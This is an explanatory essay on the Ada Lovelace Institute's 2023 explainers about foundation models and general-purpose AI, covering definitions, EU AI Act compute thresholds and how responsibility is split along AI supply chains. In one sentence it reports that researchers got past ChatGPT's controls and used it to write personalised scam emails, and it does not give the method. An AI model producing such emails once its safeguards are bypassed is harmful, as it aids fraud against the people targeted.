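# The Ada Lovelace Institute's explainers on foundation models and general-purpose AI

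## The three explainers and how they define a foundation model

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust, founded it in 2018 in partnership with bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society, and committed £5 million over five years. According to the institute's *Our funders* page, the Foundation still funds it, with some money from elsewhere.

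In 2023 the Institute published three explainers about foundation models, the large AI models that one company trains and many others build products on. OpenAI's GPT-4, used in the chatbot ChatGPT, was the best-known example that year. EU lawmakers call much the same technology general-purpose AI, or GPAI.

The earliest text is *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (2023), a blog post of 10 February in which Sabrina Küspert, Nicolas Moës and Connor Dunlop address the policymakers then shaping the EU's AI Act. They wrote in a personal capacity. Moës has since become Vice-Chair of the Act's Scientific Panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

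Ian Brown, an internet regulation consultant and former scientific officer in the UK's digital department, published the much longer *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* on 29 June 2023. He wrote it mainly for British policymakers and regulators, with substantive contributions from the Institute's Elliot Jones and Andrew Strait. The digital department, the state research funder UKRI and a University of Edinburgh programme supported the work at the start, though Brown states that the findings do not represent the department's views.

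The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* followed on 17 July 2023, with no named author. The Institute meant it for anyone who wanted to learn about the subject, particularly people in technology policy and regulation. It contains most of the shared vocabulary.

All three explainers respond to a need for clear definitions that had become urgent within a few months. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Then ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, and, as Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* recounts, EU policymakers had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for narrow uses. Meanwhile, the British government was drawing up an approach that left AI to existing laws and sector regulators, and each regulator would need to know what kind of system it was dealing with. Küspert and colleagues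 put the definition of GPAI first among five challenges for legislators. They wanted an evidence-based definition that allowed for degrees of generality, but doubted that the tools for measuring generality were ready.

### Range of output or breadth of training

The July explainer's working definition of a foundation model is a model "designed to produce a wide and general variety of outputs" that can stand alone or serve as the base for other applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits the second half of this definition to the February blog post, in which Küspert and colleagues wrote about GPAI models rather than foundation models. The first half also closely resembles the post's phrase "designed for generality of output".

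The term came from Stanford University. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined a foundation model as any model that developers train on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, and can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the raw data and need no human labels. For example, the model may learn by predicting hidden words in sentences across an enormous body of text. Adaptation can mean fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, or just giving the model a written instruction, called a prompt.

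So the Institute defines a foundation model by its outputs, while Stanford defines it by its training data and what others can adapt it to do. GPT-4 meets both definitions, but BERT meets only Stanford's. BERT is a Google language model that learned by predicting missing words, and it is the first of Stanford's examples. As Google trained it, BERT does little except fill gaps in text, so it doesn't produce a wide variety of outputs. Its value lies in the models adapted from it, such as BioBERT, which researchers in Korea developed to extract information from biomedical papers. The Institute includes BERT and BioBERT in its own table of foundation models and applications, in effect using Stanford's definition there.

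The word "designed" causes a further difficulty because it makes the definition depend on the developer's intention, and developers keep discovering abilities they did not plan. Bommasani and colleagues stress that much of what these models do emerged without anyone designing it. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a new task from a prompt alone, an ability that was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Küspert and colleagues had themselves listed unexpected capabilities among the key characteristics of GPAI.

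There is still a reasonable case for the Institute's choice, because its readers could see for themselves that ChatGPT wrote emails and summarised reports, while few people outside OpenAI could inspect the training data. The Institute also quotes the Stanford definition a few paragraphs later, and calls the scale of data and computing a defining characteristic. But it does not say which definition applies when the two conflict.

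Stanford's researchers also considered the name "general-purpose model" but rejected it. They wrote that it conveyed that the models serve many tasks but missed "their unfinished character and the need for adaptation". A foundation is incomplete, and its faults pass into whatever other people build on it. The Institute presents "general-purpose AI" as another name for the same thing, which is fair enough for a lay reader, but that name leaves out the incompleteness that the researchers most wanted to convey.

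Foundation models differ from narrow AI systems, which are built for one purpose and not intended for reuse elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a bank's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default, which could not also serve as a chatbot for the bank's customers. The Institute concludes that the benefits and harms of a foundation model are harder to foresee, because its developer does not know in advance what people will use it for. Someone checking the loan model knows to look for unfair refusals, but to check GPT-4 they would first have to ask what it is for.

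Both narrow and foundation models can be unimodal, working in one medium such as text, or multimodal, working in several. The number of media a model handles therefore does not determine whether it is a foundation model.

### The neighbouring terms

Around "foundation model" the Institute arranges four other terms, two that it considers established and two that it considers contested.

Generative AI means systems that create content such as text, images or audio. The category overlaps with foundation models but isn't identical to them. For example, many tools that use generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique in which one neural network produces fakes and a second tries to detect them, do only one job. Nvidia's StyleGAN, which makes photorealistic faces, is one of these. The Ada Lovelace Institute correctly distinguishes generative AI from foundation models, but blurs the distinction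 by discussing generative AI under the heading "Types of foundation model". It is also inconsistent about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, which it describes in one place as a foundation model and in another as an application built on one.

Large language models are trained to predict text and have from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The Institute describes them as the basis of most foundation models, though some developers train on images or robotics data. It also notes that the category was already becoming less distinct in 2023, as language models began to accept images.

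The first contested term is "frontier model", which refers to the most capable foundation models at a given time. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive. The Institute objects that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is at the frontier. People sometimes use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, as a stand-in. The Institute accepts that compute is measurable and roughly tracks what people mean by "frontier", but warns that the link may weaken as training becomes more efficient.

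Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is contested for a different reason. The term names an aspiration, and the companies and researchers who use it do not define it consistently. The Institute quotes Microsoft researchers, who describe broad capabilities, including reasoning and planning, "at or above human-level". It also quotes two definitions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The first describes a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, and the second describes one that can perform all the tasks a human can. The first, much weaker definition is close to the Institute's own description of a foundation model, which makes its flat statement that no current model could count as AGI less secure than it sounds.

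Both objections rest on the Institute's view that terminology is "socially constructed" and that readers need to know who introduced a word and why. The glossary therefore has a column for origins, which lists "frontier model" as a term used by the UK government and AGI as one used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. For the same reason, the Institute calls the whole explainer a "snapshot in time" and says it is not trying to settle the terminology. This position is sensible for a guide to usage but less helpful to someone who has to apply a rule.

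### Where a regulator would draw the line

A regulator needs to know which models count as foundation models, but the July definition sets no threshold for how wide a variety of outputs a model must produce. The example of the bank's loan model doesn't help with borderline cases, because that model is clearly not a foundation model.

Stanford's definition has the same problem, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued in the same month. That paper tries to narrow "broad data" to data covering many economically or strategically useful tasks, so that a scrape of the web would qualify but a set of weather records would not. It contrasts language models, which clearly suit many tasks, with a model that only generates music, which suits far fewer. It then concedes that such concepts may be too vague for regulation, although judges often rule on vague concepts, and that none of the alternatives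 it examines is fully satisfying. The Institute was therefore not alone in leaving the boundary unclear, but it was writing for people who were about to set one and could have told them that it was missing.

The Institute's treatment of GPAI is harder to excuse. In a note that appears in both the June and July explainers, it says that foundation models are "also known as" GPAI, that the definitions are similar and sometimes overlap, and that it uses "foundation models" except in quotations or where a particular point needs the other term. But the European Parliament had already given the two terms different meanings in May 2023. It defined a GPAI system as one that people could adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", and a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to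 many distinctive tasks. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classes GPT-4, BERT and DALL·E as foundation models.

Brown correctly reported in June that the Parliament treated foundation models and generative AI as sub-categories of GPAI, with separate rules for each. The July explainer's glossary cites the same parliamentary document for both "foundation model" and "GPAI", but says only that people often use the terms interchangeably. A reader who relied on it to follow the Brussels negotiations that summer would have misunderstood what the Parliament was proposing.

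The final AI Act, published in July 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" instead of the Parliament's "foundation model" and wider "GPAI" category. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* treats this as simply the new name for foundation models. Such a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems. Models still in research or prototyping do not count. The article says the wording is likely to draw objections because it could cover so many kinds of technology.

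Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* likewise equates the Act's GPAI model with what researchers call a foundation model. A law article of June 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, still uses the terms interchangeably, writing "GPAI or foundation models". The Institute's equation of the two therefore describes the final Act fairly well, although it was a poor description of the text under negotiation.

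The explainer does conflict with the Act on one point, the distinction between models and systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the rule that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", since they need further parts, such as a user interface. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a system is a GPAI system if it contains a GPAI model and can itself serve many purposes. By these definitions, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The Institute introduces a foundation model as "an emerging type of AI system", later defines it as a model, and adds that it can be a standalone system. This loose usage did little harm in 2023, but today it would confuse anyone trying to work out which chapter of the Act applies.

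The Act did not put a number on "significant generality". The European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission decided that a precise list of the capabilities or tasks that make a model general was not feasible, and used training compute and type of output instead. As an indicative test, a model counts as GPAI if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

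PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* translates this as roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb shows how large. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, used roughly 3 × 10²³, which exceeds that threshold. BERT falls short by a factor of more than a hundred, so it would not meet the Commission's indicative test, although it is Stanford's first example of a foundation model and Tech Policy Press also offers it as an example under the Act.

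That would not settle BERT's status, because the criterion is only a presumption. The law firm Freshfields points out that a model above the threshold is not GPAI if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, and that one below it may still qualify if it is general enough. The draft guidelines had set a lower threshold of 10²², so the Commission's final threshold covers fewer models.

The Act itself sets a second, higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This places it in the class of GPAI models "with systemic risk" and brings extra obligations. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become the provider of a GPAI model itself. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute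 that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, as the Institute describes it, would usually use far less.

In the July explainer, the Institute had reservations about using compute to define "frontier" models, because it saw compute as a convenient proxy that might not last. The Commission now uses that proxy for the whole category of general-purpose AI models, and addresses the same concern by calling the number indicative. The law still lacks the measure of generality that Küspert and colleagues had hoped for.

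The Act's GPAI chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, mainly to deal with delays in implementation. The 21 October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) briefing mentions postponed rules for high-risk systems and some added prohibitions, but no change to the GPAI definition.

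### What has dated

The Institute's page lists one revision, made in July 2024 and only to the supply chain diagram. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July that year. In October 2024 the text and glossary were still those of 2023, and no later revision is known. The Institute has kept its preferred term, and its later project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, repeats the terminology note almost word for word.

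The glossary entry for GPAI is the most misleading of the outdated entries. It gives the Parliament's draft wording as the term's meaning "under the EU AI Act", but that definition never became law. It also describes a system, whereas the Act refers to a model. The entry for "frontier model" is out of date too. It mentions Ian Hogarth as chair of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce within a few months, using a word that the Institute had marked as contested.

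Many of the examples are now out of date. Microsoft has since renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, and Google has renamed Bard as Gemini. The explainer describes GPT-4 as producing only text, but OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a version that could also speak, two months before the Institute updated its diagram. The explainer also describes training data as "billions of words", which was a low figure even then, and developers now use trillions.

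The outdated list of capabilities matters more, because it affects how a reader pictures the risks. The Institute mentions translating, summarising, drafting emails, answering questions and creating media. Only one entry in its table, a model from the company Adept that clicks and types in a web browser, resembles software that acts on a user's behalf. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum was considering AI agents as an area of work, and the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

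The 2023 statement that AGI does not exist now needs a qualification. The leading models of late 2026 easily meet the weaker of the two ISO/IEC descriptions in the explainer, which is doing a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, but they don't meet the stronger one, which is doing every task that a human can perform.

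## How the explainers divide responsibility along the supply chain

Once a regulator has decided which models count as foundation models, it has to decide who is responsible for them. One company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a third may use that product on members of the public. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others. The February and June 2023 explainers both address this problem, but they differ on whether a developer's duties should depend on how it releases its model.

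### API access and open-source release

Küspert and colleagues compare the two main ways of releasing a general-purpose model. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the provider's servers, and a customer's software sends it requests and gets the output back. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and DALL·E this way. With open-source release, the provider publishes all or part of the model, and anyone can download it, change it and pass it on under a licence. Stability AI and RunwayML did this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator much like DALL·E.

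A provider that offers its model through an API stays largely in control, because it can choose its customers, log what they do and cut off those who misuse the model. A provider that publishes its model gives up this control, though it can adopt improvements that other people make. Someone who downloads a model can examine and change its parameters, while an API customer may see only the outputs, or may be able to fine-tune the model within limits the provider sets.

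Open models are free to download, but users have to find their own computing power to run them, and the cost can stop a small firm from even loading the model. API access usually includes the necessary computing power. API providers charge a subscription or a fee per use. Open-source providers can sell hosting, support or an enhanced version, and they gain a reputation and a pool of engineers who already know their models. Küspert and colleagues therefore want legislators to distinguish volunteers who share their work from companies that publish models as a commercial strategy.

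Küspert and colleagues see a difficult trade-off between offering a model through an API and releasing it openly. APIs allow more safeguards but concentrate power in a few companies. Open release lets more people study and adapt a model, but they say the lack of guardrails had already led to sexist and racist images and to copyright lawsuits. The lawsuits are a weak example, because they mostly concern pictures copied to train the model, which a company can do just as easily for a closed model. The New York Times sued OpenAI over its closed models that December.

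The authors give three reasons why EU product law, the pattern for the AI Act, fits these models badly:

- Product law deals with tangible goods, but a general-purpose model passes through many firms with different degrees of control, and can show new abilities after its launch.
- Product law assumes an intended purpose, but developers had already used GPT-3 in more than 600 apps for over 100 purposes.
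- Risks reach users in different ways depending on whether the provider chose an API or open-source release, so a single set of rules is hard to write.

Despite the third reason, Küspert and colleagues argue that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same whether a provider releases its model through an API, as open source or in some other way. They would vary only the methods of compliance and enforcement. They say separate rules would distort the market by favouring one business model. Such rules would also become outdated quickly, because providers might adopt other arrangements. Küspert and colleagues list seven, such as letting consultancies resell a model under their own name.

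This argument is persuasive for what a provider can do before release, such as testing and documentation. It is less helpful after release, when a provider can suspend an API customer who is running a scam but cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Seven kinds of supply chain

Brown starts with Britain's sector regulators, which deal mainly with companies that offer AI products and services. He points out that these companies often cannot meet their legal duties without information from their suppliers. He relies on a rapid review of existing literature, including preprints. The review followed initial hypotheses from UKRI, and his supply chains are theoretical examples.

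Brown takes his list of supply chains from *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which Engler and Renda wrote in 2022 for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Engler and Renda drew up the list to show that the draft Act wrongly assumed AI systems pass directly from one provider to one user. Brown's version follows, with "deployer" meaning an organisation that uses an AI system.

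| Supply chain | Actors | Who can deal with the risks |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system for itself | One | The company, as long as it keeps the necessary staff |
| A company combines systems and components from several suppliers | Three or more | Unclear, since the company may understand the parts only in outline |
| A deployer queries a developer's model through a limited API | Two | Mainly the developer, because the deployer may be unable to correct the model |
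| A contractor builds a custom system for a deployer | Two | The deployer has control but may not have the expertise |
| A deployer buys a complete system and trains it further on its own data | Two | Both, with the developer keeping some control |
| A deployer buys a system with direct access to the model and retrains it | Two | Mainly the deployer |
| A deployer buys code and trains a model on its own data | Two | Mainly the deployer |

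Brown says the list runs from simple to complex, but he puts the chain with several suppliers second, while Engler and Renda sensibly put it last.

A more important difference concerns APIs. Brown thinks the developer of an API model should take primary responsibility for its risks, because no one else can change the model. Engler and Renda noted that, under the draft Act, a customer building a high-risk product on such a model would have to vouch for a system it could not "fully observe, let alone control". They recommended that the Act discourage API access for high-risk uses and exempt models released as free, open-source software.

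Both arguments start from the fact that API customers cannot see inside the model. Brown would move responsibility to the developer, while Engler and Renda would steer customers towards models they can inspect. Brown's solution seems more practical for small firms, which would otherwise need the computing power and staff to run a model themselves.

Engler and Renda also noticed a loophole. A contractor that built a fraud detection system for a bank would not count as the system's provider, because the bank would put it into service. Developers could thus avoid the Act's requirements by selling their labour instead of a finished product.

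### Brown's four principles

To divide responsibility within any of these chains, Brown proposes four principles, each of which he applies to one chain.

**Transparency** concerns what each actor can tell the others. Suppose a deployer buys a complete system from a developer and trains it further on its own data. If the system then behaves badly, the cause could be either the original or the later training, and neither company can tell which without information from the other. Brown recommends model cards and datasheets, short documents in which a developer records how it built and tested a model and what data it used. He says information should also travel back up the chain, as it does when users report software bugs, and companies should save dated versions of their systems so that an investigator can examine the one that caused the harm.

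Brown accepts that publishing information does not make anyone act on it. Developers can also refuse to publish, as OpenAI and Google had just done when they declined to describe the design and training data of GPT-4 and Bard, citing competition and safety. He therefore wants the British government to make disclosure compulsory.

**Incentivisation** concerns who has a reason to reduce the risks and how a regulator can create one. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who acknowledged harms but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in production should deal with them. His example is a firm that sells training code. A regulator could make the deployer check that its supplier had assessed the risks, or make the supplier sell only to deployers that agreed to test the finished system. The first option is more realistic in Britain, where the deployer will usually be a local company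 and the supplier may be abroad.

**Efficacy** concerns who can best find and fix a problem. For a model offered through an API, that is usually the developer. Brown compares this with a 1916 New York ruling that Buick could not sell a car without testing its component parts, since neither the buyer nor the local dealer had much insight into how Buick made it.

Companies can use contracts to agree who will watch for errors and who will correct them. For a custom-built system, the deployer might monitor it and the developer might promise to fix any errors the deployer reports.

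The contract principle is the weakest of the four because, as Brown himself says, upstream suppliers are often much larger than their customers, who have to accept standard terms, as they already do with cloud services. A supplier can use those terms to pass on responsibility for faults that only it can repair. Contracts may also misdescribe what the parties do. Brown notes that AI suppliers often call themselves data processors, which act on a customer's instructions. Legally, they may be controllers, which decide how and why to use personal data and have heavier duties. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asked companies how they decide which of these roles they have.

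The principles can also point to different actors. A small deployer may have the strongest incentive to fix a biased product, because its customers will complain, but be unable to fix it. Brown does not rank the principles, although in practice he tends to assign responsibility based on efficacy.

### From the model developer to the job applicant

According to Brown, a foundation model changes the supply chain in three ways. The developer finds it harder to know what people will use the model for, many more sector regulators have to assess it, and a single fault can spread to every product that other companies build on it.

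He illustrates this with recruitment software. A developer trains a foundation model on its own data, public data and material scraped from the web. A software firm then fine-tunes the model for recruitment through an API, using data from its clients, and sells the result as an online service. Employers and recruitment agencies buy the service to help them decide which applicants to take forward.

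Brown would require the foundation model developer to test the model for bias, on the grounds that only the developer has the necessary access. One correction then helps every product built on the model. The software firm would have similar duties for its own version. This division of duties answers the objection that small firms cannot repair a model they do not control, but Brown overstates how much testing requires the developer's access. Anyone with API access can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. An outsider cannot easily find the cause of a difference, however, or remove it from the underlying model.

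The developer's test also cannot show whether the recruitment tool is fair. If the software firm's clients have mostly hired men, fine-tuning on their records could make the tool favour men, even if the original model did not. The software firm is best placed to detect this. The employer knows who applied and whom the tool ranked highly or rejected, so it can notice a pattern that appears only among its own applicants.

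Brown is less convincing on who should keep the records. He has the foundation model developer update the datasheet and model card for the fine-tuned version, and the software firm and its customers can retrieve both documents on demand. The developer hosts that version, but the data used to fine-tune it came from the software firm's clients, so a useful datasheet would need input from the software firm too.

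Two British regulators could then ask for these documents. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) would want evidence that employers were not discriminating, and employers would have to take account of its code of practice on employment. The Information Commissioner's Office would look at whether the use of applicants' personal data was fair and lawful. Both regulators cover the whole economy, and recruitment has no specialist regulator. Brown suspects that companies are more likely to respect equality law where a specialist regulator enforces it, as in finance. If the model developer is outside British jurisdiction, the regulator would have to put pressure on the employer and hope that the pressure reached the developer through the contract.

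Brown largely accepts that no developer can foresee every use of a general model, which is an objection to putting so much responsibility upstream. He cites research showing that developers often lose track of what a client does with a system after the prototype stage. He also compares a developer's efforts to prevent misuse with content moderation, where even the best systems catch only some of the banned material. He concludes that deployers must keep some of the responsibility, since they know the setting where the system is used.

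The job applicant has the least power in this chain, and the explainers' original terms barely covered them. Brown uses "end users" for the people or businesses that a system ultimately affects, which groups the employer who bought the software with the applicant it rejected. The Ada Lovelace Institute improved on this in July 2024, when it redrew the supply chain diagram in its foundation model explainer to include "affected persons" and mark out the development, pre-deployment and deployment stages. The new diagram shows that a fault in development can harm someone who never chose to use the product, but it does not show how that person could complain to a company further up the chain.

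### When the developer publishes the model

Brown differs most clearly from Küspert and colleagues on how models are released. He places the options on a scale from models that a company keeps to itself, through staged release and API access, to full open-source publication. He argues that the more closed the release, the more control the developer has and the more responsibility it should bear.

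The two positions are partly compatible. Küspert and colleagues mainly discuss the quality of the model, while Brown also considers what people do with it later. A developer could have the same duty to test its model under either kind of release, and a further duty to monitor use if it kept the model on its own servers. But under Brown's rule alone, a company could reduce its responsibilities by publishing a model that it had good reason to keep closed.

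Brown considers restrictions on publishing open-source models but doubts that they would work, because developers in other countries would carry on and the techniques and data would still circulate. He gives the example of a drug company's experiment in which a model generated the structures of 40,000 highly toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers had used a public database and software based on open-source tools, which would have remained available even if publishing the model were banned. He also notes that American attempts to stop the spread of encryption in the 1980s and 1990s failed, though he concedes that encryption software is far easier to make than a large AI model. Restrictions would also slow research outside the largest companies, including research on safety.

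Keeping a model closed is not a complete safeguard either. Researchers got past ChatGPT's controls and used it to write personalised scam emails. Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked in March 2023 and outside developers soon began building on them.

### What EU law now requires

The final AI Act divides duties among the actors roughly as Brown suggested, but it exempts open models from some of them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they release the model and its weights under a free and open-source licence. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption, and their providers must also assess and reduce those risks.

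This compromise goes against the recommendations of Küspert and colleagues and of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), which asked negotiators that October not to exempt open-source foundation models. It partly follows Engler and Renda. The reasoning is that a downstream firm can examine an open model itself, although a recruitment software firm cannot tell from a file of weights what text the model was trained on or what tests it failed.

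That software firm can have two different roles under the Act. Fine-tuning will rarely make it the provider of a general-purpose model, and if it does, its obligations are limited to the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Selling a recruitment tool brings other duties, because the Commission lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. The firm that puts such a system on the market has to manage its risks, check its data and document how it works. A company that later puts its own name on the tool, or substantially modifies it, can take over these duties. In the case of rebranding, companies may agree a different division by contract, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, so the division can still depend on bargaining power.

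Employers are deployers under the Act, so they must follow the system's instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell applicants they are using it. These duties are lighter than the software firm's, which fits Brown's view that deployers should handle what depends on the setting.

The Act also regulates the contract between the software firm and its suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, they must specify in writing the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs, and the amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. This addresses Brown's worry that a small firm would get no information. It does less about unequal terms, because the European Parliament's 2023 draft would have made unfair terms imposed on small companies unenforceable, but the final Act offers only voluntary model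 terms.

Most of this does not yet apply to recruitment. The Council gave the amending law final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law delays the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research reports. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments merely bought time. As of December 2026, the model developer already has enforceable duties, but the software firm and the employer do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

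Recent research suggests that even the full set of rules will be hard to apply. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, finds that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for. Between the model and the finished product, companies may add system prompts, safety filters, knowledge bases, memory and other software tools, any of which can alter the result. A fault could therefore start in many places, even in a two-company chain like those in Brown's list.

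Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an investigator may be unable to trace an error back to its origin, because one AI system's output increasingly serves as another's input or training data, and different sources can produce the same output. Model cards would not solve this more basic problem. They also argue that customers become locked in, because an application built around one model's peculiarities is expensive to move to another. A software firm that cannot afford to leave its supplier has little chance of negotiating a better contract. The analysis is conceptual and uses a healthcare example in three simplified markets, so it identifies plausible obstacles but does not measure how common they are.

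Hopkins and colleagues also distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Brown's principles deal mostly with prevention and correction. He says less about compensation, though he notes that a company that has to pay may try to recover the money from its suppliers. A rejected applicant first has to prove that the software was at fault, which is difficult. Brown expected the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive to help by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

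## Who used the explainers: policymakers, researchers and journalists

Parts of the final AI Act resemble what Brown proposed, but that does not show that EU policymakers had read his work. Others had made similar arguments, so nobody can trace those parts of the Act to him alone. Engler and Renda had made many of the same points a year earlier. European civil society groups had also warned in October 2022 that any fault in a general-purpose system would reappear in everything built on it, and the July explainer quotes their letter.

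The clearest sign that someone used the explainers is a definition they adopted and credited to the Institute. A citation shows that an author knew of the text, but not that it changed the author's mind. A link shows only that readers could have found it. Press coverage of a later Institute report may have nothing to do with the explainers. Similar wording without credit is hard to judge, because both writers may have taken it from the same source.

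### Borrowed definitions and a borrowed diagram

The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office, credits Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the Ada Lovelace Institute as sources for the undated entry on foundation models in its online glossary. Most of the definition, which describes models trained on broad data and adaptable to many downstream tasks, is Stanford's. The Institute seems to have supplied the alternative name "GPAI" and the three examples (text synthesis, image manipulation and audio generation), which appear in the same order in the July explainer's introduction. The Centre did not use the Institute's definition, which starts from the variety of a model's outputs.

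The entry also calls foundation models "a type of Generative AI model". Neither source supports this definition, and it would exclude BERT. The explainer may have added to the confusion by treating generative AI as one of the "Types of foundation model", although that suggests the opposite relationship.

Two competition lawyers, Stucke and Ezrachi, make the most substantial academic use of the explainers in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (2025). They examine whether AI will weaken the largest technology companies or entrench them. The University of Oxford's record of the article, *Antitrust and AI supply chains* (2024), lists it as peer reviewed.

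Stucke and Ezrachi use both competing definitions, opening with Stanford's and quoting the Institute's in full when they explain the technology. They also quote the explainer's description of narrow AI and retell its example of a bank's loan model. In the main text, they name the Institute only as the source of a supply chain diagram, and they cite the quotations in numbered notes. The quoted wording points to the July explainer because it includes the phrase "a wide and general variety of outputs", which the Institute shortened to "a wide variety of outputs" in its publications that October.

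The law journal's quotation from the explainer includes the part of the definition that came from a February blog post by Küspert and colleagues.

Stucke and Ezrachi's article relies more on the Institute's diagram than on the definition. The Institute wanted policymakers to look beyond the original developer to the other companies in the chain. Stucke and Ezrachi use the diagram to ask who controls each layer. In a competitive market, they say, every layer would have several rivals and no company would operate in more than one layer.

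Nvidia had an estimated 80 per cent of the market for the specialised chips used to train AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two thirds of the market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2021. The same large companies were developing their own models, investing in other developers and adding AI to their existing products. OpenAI's terms also barred start-ups that built on its models from using the output to develop competing models.

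Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that a few companies could dominate the whole chain, though they accept that cheaper computing, better open models or easier switching might prevent this. Küspert and colleagues had warned that APIs concentrate power, and Brown had worried about small customers' weak bargaining power, but neither text examined market shares. The diagram therefore helped Stucke and Ezrachi organise an argument that the explainers had only touched on. They rely on figures from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, for the companies' investments and expansion into other layers.

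Other writers have used the explainer's words without crediting it. SAS-DHRH's *Models*, a page in a digital humanities toolkit, repeats several of the explainer's sentences almost exactly, including those on fine-tuning and on how faults spread to other applications. The page credits Stanford with introducing the term "foundation model" but does not mention the Institute. It mixes the two definitions, describing foundation models as both trained on broad data and "designed to produce a wide and general variety of outputs". The explainer called these models "difficult – but important – to regulate", but the toolkit says only that regulating them is difficult. The toolkit also copied the explainer's statement that GPT-4 produces only text, which is now out of date.

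Copying on that scale is unlikely to be a coincidence, but resemblances are often much weaker. In June 2026 the law firm RPC published a guide with the same title as the July explainer. Both treat general-purpose AI as another name for foundation models and mention ChatGPT and Midjourney, but these are obvious things to include. RPC also refers to a wide range of "tasks and operations", a phrase that does not appear in the explainer. Stucke and Ezrachi quote almost the same words in a separate passage, which suggests that RPC may have used another source.

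These works all seem to have borrowed only from the July explainer. None of them mentions Brown's paper in the main text, perhaps because a definition or a diagram is much easier to reuse than a long argument about responsibility.

### A briefing on the California Senate's website

In October 2023 the Institute published an evidence review, *Foundation models in the public sector*, and a shorter policy briefing with the same title. The California State Senate's website has a copy of the briefing. The briefing's first footnote cites the July explainer, and a list on the last page gives the explainer's address again.

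The copy is in the same folder as the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *California at the Forefront* (2024), the background paper for a hearing on 21 February 2024 about how state agencies should use AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had issued an executive order on the subject in September 2023. Someone most likely posted the copy because a British briefing on AI in government would have been suitable reading for that hearing. The committee's *2024 Informational Hearings* (2024) page also lists an August hearing about AI in emergency response, but the briefing fits that subject less well.

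The committee's background paper doesn't confirm the connection. It summarises dozens of bills, including one intended to define artificial intelligence, but doesn't mention the Institute or use the term "foundation model".

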